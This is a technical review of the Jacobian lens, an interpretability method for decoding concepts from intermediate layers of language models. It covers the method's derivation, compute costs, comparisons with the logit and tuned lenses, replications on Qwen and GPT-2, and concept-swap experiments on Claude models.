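In both contexts, later layers copy some of the activation's second coordinate into the first, but three times as much in the second context. Suppose a token has the unembedding row u = (1, 0), which reads only the first coordinate, and the activation is h = (0, 1), which has only the second. The logit lens gives the token a score of u · h = 0. The Jacobian lens first computes Jh = (2, 1), so the token's score before normalization is 2. The token's J-lens vector is Jᵀu = (1, 2), the average of its gradients in the two contexts, (1, 1) and (1, 3). A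 small increase in the activation's second coordinate raises the token's score at a rate of 1 in the first context and 3 in the second, and the lens uses the average rate, 2.

Now suppose that in both contexts the remaining layers also add a constant b = (−5, 0), and that a second token has the row (0, 1). The final activation is then (−4, 1) in the first context and (−2, 1) in the second, so the model gives the second token the higher score both times, 1 against −4 and 1 against −2. The lens still gives the first token a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. This ranking correctly shows that the activation raises the first token's score more on average, but it doesn't predict the model's output.

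If b is the same for all activations, leaving it out removes a fixed amount, u · b, from each token's score. This amount can differ between tokens, so the omission can change which token ranks first in a single readout, but it does not change the difference between one token's scores at two positions, at least before normalization. It is therefore more reliable to compare the scores of "spider" at two positions than to compare "spider" with "insect" at one position.

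The constant is still worth leaving out, because it can improve predictions by favouring common words without carrying any information about the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found this with the tuned lens, which has a trained constant, in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they used for most of their experiments. In those layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and without the constant its readout is almost the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the next token there comes from the constant, which is the same for every input.

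Dropping b does not remove every fixed amount, however. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the lens with the best linear fit, meaning the matrix W* and constant b* that predict later final activations from h with the smallest average squared error. If μ is the average activation and ȳ the average final activation, this fit can be written

ȳ + W*(h − μ)

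The lens computes Jμ + J(h − μ), so it has Jμ where the fit has ȳ. This adds u · Jμ to each token's score regardless of the text. Subtracting μ from the activation before applying J would remove this term.

Yan and colleagues show that the average Jacobian J equals W* exactly if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and fully determine the output. Neither condition holds in a real model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects to the first condition because a few activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which is very unlike a Gaussian. The second fails because the output also depends on the activations at other positions, as Gurnee and colleagues note about a similar derivation. Regression attributes to h the effects of whatever tends to accompany it in the text, whereas a derivative with respect to h holds the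 other activations in that layer fixed.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives another reason to prefer derivatives to regression. An activation about basketball usually leads later layers to compute related ideas, and a regression would treat those ideas as part of the activation. The review argues that a tiny change to the activation does not trigger this processing, so the Jacobian captures only what the activation already contains. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a Jacobian also includes any later computation that responds smoothly to the change.

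### Variations on the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues tested several versions of the lens on Sonnet 4.5. They measured how well each version recovered intermediate concepts, which the model must work out to answer but which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also measured how much the model's output changed when they ablated each version's direction for such a concept. They report fairly consistent results across versions, with a few small differences.

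In the formula, the derivative ends at the final layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the last layer mainly adjusts the next-token probabilities and has less to do with meaning. The version that stopped at the second-to-last layer and used an ordinary mean was slightly better than the others at recovering intermediate concepts.

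One version of the lens holds the attention weights fixed, as Golden's detached Jacobian does, but differentiates the rest of the model in the usual way. Ablating the directions it produced sometimes had larger effects.

The choice of target positions is more disputed. Gurnee and colleagues tried a present-only version, which keeps only each activation's effect on its own position, and a future-only version, which keeps only its effects on later positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* interprets the results as showing that present-only versions recover intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from later positions. The review adds that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, even a present-only lens looks better than the logit lens in somewhat earlier layers, which their test may not capture well.

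Yan and colleagues obtained a more mixed result on Qwen3-8B, an open model. For each prompt, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens. Over six tasks, the ordinary lens averaged 18.7 combinations, the present-only lens 17.1 and the future-only lens 15.0. The effect of removing positions depended on the task. For arithmetic problems that test the order of operations, removing the present position cut the count from 12.8 to 6.2. For questions that require chaining two facts, removing it made almost no difference, while removing the later positions cut the count from 16.6 to 13.3. The result for chained facts fits the review's example of Michael Jordan, since a model that looks up a fact at one word often needs it several words later.

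Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of the largest pairs link a position to itself or a nearby one, and others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. When they built the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs, the average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the largest 1%, it fell to 16.5. They fitted all these lenses on just 200 examples, so some of the gain may come from removing noise that a larger sample would have averaged out.

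A median is also worth considering, because a few very large Jacobians can't dominate it. Gurnee and colleagues tried taking the median of each matrix entry across prompts. They also considered leaving out activations with unusually large norms, unusually large Jacobians and the first few positions of each text, and they tried ignoring positions where the next token is not a letter or number. No change to the data gave a meaningful improvement.

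The lens can work well with few prompts. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 and found that the lens did better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10. Adding more prompts beyond that brought modest gains. About 100 prompts are usable, according to the documentation in *jacobian-lens*. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a cosine similarity of 0.987 between lenses from two separate sets of 25 prompts.

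Cosine similarity can make two lenses look more alike than they are, because J is the sum of the identity matrix, which is the same for all models, and the layers' contribution. The lenses for the trained Olmo model and a randomly initialized copy have a similarity of 0.51, which falls to 0.008 when the identity is subtracted from both matrices.

Early layers need more text than late ones for an equally accurate estimate. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's study of the resources the method needs, found that in GPT-2-medium the error of the estimate fell with the square root of the number of prompts. The error at layer 4 of 24 was about four times as large as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need roughly sixteen times as many prompts to match layer 20's accuracy. More prompts reduce only the sampling error, so an average derivative will still be a poor description of layers whose behaviour differs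 greatly from text to text.

### What the lens costs

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per coordinate for each prompt. For the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 coordinates, the full recipe of 1,000 prompts would take 1.6 million passes, although a GPU can run several at once. The amount of compute also depends on the earliest layer to be read, since each pass has to run back that far. The lens has to be fitted only once per model.

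Reported times for computing the lens on small models are manageable. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, took about 40 minutes for 100 prompts on a single L4, a modest data-center GPU. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take between six and seven hours. A tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, reports about 11 hours for 100 prompts on a laptop with a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters. *jspace-lenses* reports about nine minutes per prompt on an Apple laptop with a DeepSeek coding model of 1.3 billion parameters, and its author stopped after running 40 prompts overnight.

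Fitting a lens to a larger model takes better hardware but not necessarily more time, because a few prompts can be enough. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* used 25 prompts for its main replication, on Qwen 3.6 27B. It also reports fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 GPUs. That lens seemed to do reasonably well on the review's tests, though it was not checked closely. According to the review, the main difficulty with still larger models will probably be running a backward pass when the model doesn't fit on one machine. Many users can skip the fitting because *jacobian lens*, a public collection, has ready-made lenses for open models.

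Backward passes can also start from random mixtures of the coordinates, which reduces the number of passes needed. Each mixture is r · y, where the entries of r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The pass gives rᵀJ, and multiplying this by r on the left gives rrᵀJ, which averages to J because rrᵀ averages to the identity matrix. A lens for Qwen2.5-7B, in a different collection also called *jspace-lenses*, uses 32 random mixtures instead of 3,584 coordinates. This takes 112 times fewer passes but makes the estimate from each prompt noisier.

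Once fitted, the lens takes little computation to use, unless it scores the whole vocabulary at many layers. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a full readout at one layer of GPT-2-medium adds about 17% to the computation needed to generate a token. Most of this addition comes from multiplying by the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens also requires. A user who knows in advance which words to look for can store their J-lens vectors and compute v · h for each. Tracking 1,000 words at five layers this way adds less than 2%.

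## What the readouts show, compared with other ways of decoding a layer

### What a high rank means

If a token ranks near the top of a Jacobian lens readout, the activation tends to raise that token's score, on average across contexts, at the current position or a later one. The model may produce the token several words later, only if someone asks about it, or never, so the readout is not a prediction of the next token. Only the order of the tokens has a clear meaning, although the lens ends with a softmax and its output therefore looks like next-token probabilities.

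For models whose final normalization only rescales the vector, the order of tokens in a J-lens readout depends only on v · h, the dot product of each token's J-lens vector v and the activation h, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains. This product is large if v and h point in similar directions, but it also grows with the length of v.

When Claude answers a question in Chinese, English words can rank highly in the readouts from its middle layers. This suggests that it works partly in English, but Neel Nanda points out in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors, perhaps because they are more common. Their scores would then vary more, so they would reach the top of the list more often. To test for a single concept, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use the cosine similarity between v and h, which does not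 depend on the length of either.

One of their experiments shows how different a readout can be from the next token. They told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readouts went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". They switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the final layers. Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never ranked first in the readout.

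A word may rank high mainly because it appears in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues mentioned a concept without asking the model to think about it, the concept still ranked first somewhere in the readouts on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised this rate only modestly. (A harder task, counting the characters in a line, gave a different pattern.) Words that appear nowhere in the prompt are therefore easier to interpret.

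A word's absence from the readout also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 used the same grammatical information to answer two questions about a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked which word came next, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never entered the readout's top ten tokens while it read the passage. When the model was asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three positions in the same passage.

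### An arithmetic problem, layer by layer

The clearest example of a readout following a calculation comes from Claude Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues gave it the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. Working through the sum step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers tracked how these three numbers ranked in the readout at each layer, at the last token of the prompt. They number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 71 is 71% of the way through the model.

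None of the three numbers ranks highly in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rise together until about layer 71, where they separate. The number 21 reaches first place, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. This is the order in which they occur in the calculation. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer, so their high ranks can't come from the lens copying the input or predicting the output.

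The researchers measured only 25 layers, about four points apart on their scale, so the timing of the steps at 21 and 42 is approximate. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that this spacing makes it hard to say how sharply the steps separate. The review still finds the result convincing, partly because directions found without the lens, by averaging differences between activations, pointed to the same layers.

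The joint climb before layer 71 is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect a general rise in number tokens. In a separate test, the model had to count the characters in a 40-character line, and the readout contained "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A high rank is therefore weak evidence for a specific number, and the order in which the numbers reach first place is more informative.

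### Recovering intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens. The sets cover chained facts, associations, multilingual questions, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes in poetry, and typos. The researchers knew each prompt's intermediate concept in advance and chose only single-token concepts.

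Each lens was applied at every layer, at one chosen position in each prompt. A concept counted as recovered at k if it was among the top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction of concepts recovered. The score is the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, over a range of values of k. A lens that always puts the concept first scores 1. Because of the logarithm, moving a concept from rank 10 to rank 1 adds as much to the score as moving it from rank 100 to rank 10.

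On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for chained facts and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token is unlikely to find the concept.

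The three lenses gave different readouts on a prompt about Mars, which the model answered with "red". From lower to higher layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appeared further down its list in some layers, but predictions of the output ranked higher.

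The logit lens does better in this comparison than its reputation might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues call it quite useful in practice and say it captures much of the same content, though less reliably in earlier layers. The test may also understate how much the two lenses differ in use, because a concept counts as recovered even if it appears in a lens's readout at only one late layer. The earlier layers also matter for finding out when the model computed "Mars".

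The test does not penalize a lens for false positives, meaning irrelevant words that it ranks alongside the right one. The researchers knew which concept to look for, but those words would matter a great deal in an investigation where nobody knows the answer in advance.

The advantage over the logit lens also appears in a much smaller model. The introductory article *J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

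*The Jacobian lens*, the tutorial that fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, also reports scores on the same six sets of prompts:

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Order of operations | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Chained facts | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Multilingual | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Associations | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Poetry | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The first four differences are large, but neither lens recovered much on the last two sets. These scores measure whether a concept is legible, not whether the model answered correctly. In one of the tutorial's examples, the prompt asks in French for the season after summer. The lens ranked "season" near the top in the middle layers, where the logit lens ranked it below 999th. However, the model's most likely next word was "année" (year) rather than "automne" (autumn).

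*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* attributes most of the gain over the logit lens to including later positions. The large lead on poetry fits this view, because at the end of a line the planned rhyme is usually several words away. Yan and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B don't settle whether the view is right, because they didn't include the logit lens.

### The worst of the three at predicting the next token

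The ranking changes if the test is how well each lens predicts the model's own output. Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens's probabilities at every layer with the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as one would expect from its training. The Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the model, with a higher KL divergence from the final prediction than even the logit lens.

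They regard the lens's poor next-token prediction as "a feature rather than a defect", because nothing in the method rewards predicting the output. In their tests, the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the intermediate steps or most affected the answer when the researchers changed them. That is a good reason not to count poor prediction against the lens, but poor prediction isn't evidence for the lens either, because a lens that returned random words would also predict badly. Evidence for the lens has to come from the intermediate concepts it reveals and from the causal tests.

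On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues measured how early the lens settles on the next token. They counted the consecutive layers, going back from the last, in which the lens's top choice was the token that actually came next in the text. The count averaged 0.94 layers for the ordinary lens and 0.63 for a lens built only from effects on later positions. It reached just 1.00 for a lens built only from effects on the current position, which should be the closest of the three to a next-token predictor.

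### Derivatives and regression

Nanda's argument for using derivatives instead of regression, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, may also explain the tuned lens's poor results. If thinking about spiders usually leads a model to the number eight, a regression will read "eight" into the spider activation, while a derivative should not.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose that the amount of "spider" in an activation, a, is always either 0 or 2. The residual stream carries it straight to the output, so the final score for "spider" is a. Later layers also contain a switch, which adds 1 to the score for "eight" if a is above 1 and otherwise adds nothing. A regression line for "eight" passes through 0 at a = 0 and 1 at a = 2, so its slope is ½. The derivative is 0 at both points, because the switch is flat there. For an activation with a = 2, the two methods give these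 scores:

regression: spider 2, eight 1

derivative: spider 2, eight 0

If the switch is replaced with a smooth response that adds a/2 to the score for "eight", the derivative is ½ everywhere and the two methods agree. The argument therefore depends on later layers responding abruptly, as they would if they had to detect a concept before using it. Real models presumably contain both kinds of response, so a derivative should reduce the contamination from later steps but not remove it.

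The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output probabilities, so the review is not quite right to describe it as a regression between activations. Training on probabilities probably makes the problem worse, because a regression on the final activation has to predict the whole vector, whereas the tuned lens needs only the parts that affect the next token. If "eight" is the next word in the example, training would favour "eight" over "spider".

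The "template lens" provides some further evidence that fitting to the output causes the skipping. Gurnee and colleagues built it mainly to handle concepts that take several tokens. It finds a word's direction by comparing activations just before that word with activations before other words, so it too relies on correlations. Its readouts sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens's do. Because the two methods differ in other ways, their shared training signal is a more plausible cause than some detail of the tuned lens.

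It is not obvious why a direction that makes the model say "basketball" should also be the one it uses to reason about basketball. Nanda's best guess is that many parts of a model need to read and write the same concept, so it is efficient for them to share one direction. Some of those parts lead to the word itself, so a derivative towards the word would pick out the shared direction. A concept that only one part of the model reads may have its own direction, which the lens would miss. On this account, the lens approximates whatever format the model uses internally.

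### Three ranges of layers

The readouts are informative only in part of the model. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues place this part between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Readouts from earlier layers are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, while those from later layers turn into predictions of the next token. The researchers call the three ranges "sensory", "workspace" and "motor", by analogy with the brain.

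They based the boundaries on several measurements. For the first, they calculated how similar each layer's J-lens vectors for different tokens are to one another, then compared these patterns between layers using centered kernel alignment. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle section and a short final one.

Another measurement is how often a top-ranked token matches the model's next-token prediction. This rate is near zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few. It is the main evidence for the boundary at 92%.

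To locate the start, they used excess kurtosis to test whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values, and is zero for a bell curve. The kurtosis of the lens's scores is near zero in the first third of the model, then rises, and falls again in the last few layers. They also checked how often the same token stays at the top across nearby positions in the text, compared with shuffled positions. This persistence is near chance in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end, where each position has its own next token to predict.

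The last measurement is how many dimensions it takes to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors. In early layers, this is a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so the vectors for different words are hard to tell apart. The fraction rises sharply at about the same depth as the other measures, and again, less sharply, near the last layer.

The agreement among these statistics is limited evidence of a change in the model, because they all come from the lens and most would look the same if it simply failed in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested the boundary at 38% without the lens. They replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close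 to one or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. This suggests that something in the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain concepts that a better method could put into words.

Before about layer 33, no two of the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses give similar readouts. Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine similarity between the Jacobian lens's vectors and the logit lens's vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely agree on the top token. This is where the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. From about layer 62, the logit lens's readouts become more like the Jacobian lens's, while the tuned lens keeps predicting the output. In the last few layers, all three agree.

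These percentages may not carry over to other models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the review found similar but less clean blocks, and the middle range appeared to consist of two or three overlapping bands. In the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, *The Jacobian lens* reports that the advantage over the logit lens began around layers 6 and 7 of 24 and peaked at layer 17, where the Jacobian lens still gave the better rank for only about 60% of the intermediate concepts. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, avoids choosing a range for each model by always reading at two-thirds of the depth, such as layer 42 of 64. Two-thirds of the depth is well inside the informative range for Sonnet 4.5.

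### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Attempts to reproduce these results on open models have come to very different conclusions. A replication by Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, which appears in the review, supports the core claims. A replication on two small versions of GPT-2, by a self-described beginner, concludes that the lens does not work on those models. The experiments differ in more than the model:

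| Model | Parameters | Texts used to fit the lens | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 25 | Rank of intermediate concepts, on new prompts | Clear success on two of six sets |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 100 | Rank of intermediate concepts, on the original prompts | Better than the logit lens on all six sets |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 124 and 355 million | 30, later 150 | Prediction of the next token and the next five | Worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer |

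For Qwen 3.6 27B, the team had to write new prompts suited to the model's abilities. They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which depends mostly on the prompts where the lens does well. For example, ranks of 1 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 2. By this measure and a causal one, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports success on the multilingual prompts, and it also counts typos as a success. Associations scored poorly, but Nanda still counts them as a success because the prompts allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked much higher than other words. That judgement is weaker evidence because it came from looking at examples by hand.

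The results for chained facts were ambiguous. The lens seemed to have a weak effect, but in the causal test, changing the answer directly always worked better than changing the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he attributes to possible mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model.

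The failure on arithmetic is surprising because a much smaller Qwen model scored 0.64 on the order of operations. The prompts and measures differed, so the two results don't directly conflict. The smaller model's score takes the best rank at any layer, which could favor a lens that lists many numbers. The review also notes that many models split numbers into separate digits, so in those models a number like 21 has no token of its own for the lens to find. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet. The Qwen 3.6 27B replication shows that the lens can recover some unstated concepts in a model from another developer, but it doesn't reproduce the lead on all six sets.

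The GPT-2 experiment checked its derivatives against small changes to the actual network and found a relative error below one in a million. It then measured how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a negligible difference at the remaining layer. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

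The GPT-2 result agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found on Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. It doesn't contradict their claim about intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 experiment didn't test. The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, where Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well.

A second GPT-2 test is more relevant because it measured predictions for each of the next five tokens, and the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the lens did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats for all five tokens. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.) In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth. These results count against using the lens to forecast the next few words. However, a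 word that an activation makes more likely on average need not be one of the next five words in a particular text, and the lens was not designed to give accurate probabilities.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the different conclusions. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts in the smallest Qwen model, which has only a little over twice as many parameters as GPT-2 medium. The measures differ more than the sizes do, though the models also differ in age and training. Running the six sets on GPT-2 would help separate these explanations, if GPT-2 can answer enough of the questions for there to be intermediate concepts to find.

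## Whether changing these directions changes the answer

A readout may list "spider" even though the model reaches its answer without using that concept. The J-lens vector for "spider" reflects only the average effect of tiny changes to the activation on the score of that one word. If the prompt asks how many legs the animal has, an experimenter still needs to test whether the vector affects the answer "8". This requires changing the activation enough to replace one concept with another, then running the remaining layers and checking the answer.

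### Three ways to edit an activation

Gurnee and colleagues edit activations by steering, ablation and coordinate swaps. Steering adds a multiple of a token's J-lens vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The experimenter chooses the strength α, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the concept. A weak push may do nothing, while a very strong one produces an activation unlike any the model normally computes. Ablation requires no choice of strength because it removes the activation's whole component along v, just as with a probe's direction. The dot product of v and the activation is then zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value, since the average activation may have a nonzero component along v. Ablation can therefore push a concept below its usual level.

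A coordinate swap replaces one concept with another. Let v_s be the vector of the concept to take out (the source) and v_t the vector of the concept to put in (the target). Any activation can be written as

h = c_s v_s + c_t v_t + r

where r is perpendicular to both vectors. The coordinates c_s and c_t are the amounts of the two concepts. They generally differ from the dot products v_s · h and v_t · h, because the vectors for related words such as "spider" and "ant" may overlap, and each dot product then includes some of the other concept. To separate the two, Gurnee and colleagues make the vectors the columns of a matrix V and use its pseudoinverse V†:

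c = V†h, where V† = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This gives the pair of coordinates for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to h. The edited activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. Multiplying this out gives

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

A swap therefore amounts to steering along the difference between the two vectors, with a strength that depends on the activation. If the activation contains equal amounts of both concepts, the swap does nothing.

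For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0) for "spider", v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the activation h = (2, 0, 5). The activation contains 2 units of "spider" and none of "ant", although its dot product with the "ant" vector is 1.2. The swap produces (1.2, 1.6, 5), which contains 2 units of "ant" and no "spider". If the swap had used the dot products as coordinates, the result would have contained 1.2 units of "spider" and 0.8 of "ant".

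In some experiments, Gurnee and colleagues double the strength of the swap. In the example, this would leave −2 units of "spider" and 4 of "ant", which goes well past a simple exchange.

Most of the experiments apply the swap at every token position and in a range of layers. Taken literally, the formula would swap the concepts in one layer and swap them back in the next. Gurnee and colleagues describe these swaps as "clamped", which presumably means that the coordinates stay at their swapped values throughout.

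### From spider to ant

The simplest example uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the readout contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the coordinates of "spider" and "ant" at every token position, the model's top prediction changed to 6, the number of legs on an ant. The swap introduced "ant" but not the number 6, so later layers had to produce the number.

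Swaps also worked in less factual tasks. Given a couplet's first line ending in "night", the model planned to rhyme it with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the direction for "fight" was replaced with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is more interesting than the change of rhyme, because the model fitted "morning" to a rhyme it had not yet written.

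In another test, the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Replacing the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". A fourth prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The readouts contained words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the experimenters swapped these strategies between the two prompts, the model's choice reversed in both.

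Gurnee and colleagues measured how often such swaps work on 50 two-hop prompts, which chain two facts. For each prompt, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random alternative from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the answer for the alternative became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random disruption would rarely produce these results, because each success requires one particular answer out of the whole vocabulary.

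In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) independently reimplemented the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and got a similar result. Their two-hop swaps succeeded in 52% of trials, even though the unedited model answered only 63% of the questions correctly.

### One swap, several questions

If later layers use the J-lens vector for "France", then replacing it with the vector for "China" should change the answers to many different questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues tested this same swap on prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

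The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts, which give 12 ordered pairs of source and target, and four types of question, so there were 48 trials per category and 192 in all. The target's answer became the top prediction in 76 trials (40%). At double strength, it did so in 101 (53%). Wang and Reid report 42% on Qwen3.6-27B at normal strength.

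Success varied by category. Swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, swaps of months sometimes worked, and swaps of animals rarely did. Swaps of number words never worked at normal strength. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, while the target's answer often appeared further down the list. Gurnee and colleagues think the edit moved the activation in the right direction, but not far enough.

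The failures mostly involved concepts that were weakly present in the readout before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues measured a concept's presence as the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words, and it predicted well whether a swap would succeed. That is partly because the swap formula makes the size of the edit proportional to c_s − c_t, so an activation with little of either concept hardly changes.

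Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the results for number words. The model may compute with small integers in a part of the activation that J-lens vectors don't capture. Or the relevant information may lie along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the number tokens, so the swap would edit the wrong direction.

Other experiments show that swapping numbers can change the answer. When the model had to state the length of a line of text, it correctly answered 46. A swap that mapped each number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties changed the answer to 65. In Sonnet 4.5, with the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", swapping the computed values 21 and 42 redirected the answer, but swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. That lack of effect fits the first explanation, since the initial addition may take place outside the J-lens directions.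 But poorly matched vectors for 4 and 17 would give the same result, so this experiment doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

The evidence of mismatched directions is better for concepts that take several tokens to write. The lens has no vector for "Tchaikovsky", only for fragments such as "tch". Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for whole words with their template lens. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these vectors changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of the names did not. Over 112 swaps, the J-lens vectors' success rate fell considerably for concepts of more than one token, but the template vectors' success rate did not. At least some failures therefore come from the lens's vocabulary rather than from how the model reasons.

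### When a swap leaves the behaviour unchanged

A concept can also appear clearly in the readout without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages, each in a recognizable language that the text did not name. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still tell when a sentence in the passage had switched to French. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks.

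A possible weakness of this result is that the swap covered the question but not the passage, so the model could still draw on unedited activations from the Spanish text when it continued the passage. The experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. When the question was which letter the number starts with, swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from F to S. But when the model continued the text, it still broke lines at the same width, and number words were almost absent from the readouts. The model must track line length to break lines correctly, so it evidently does so in another form.

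### Ablations and the other lenses

Researchers can edit activations with vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens in the same way. On two-hop prompts, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed Sonnet 4.5's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the corresponding vector from either other lens. Swaps along J-lens vectors also redirected the answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps are stronger evidence than the ablations because a swap succeeds only if the model gives a specific new answer, while a larger KL divergence could just mean that the ablation removed more of the activation.

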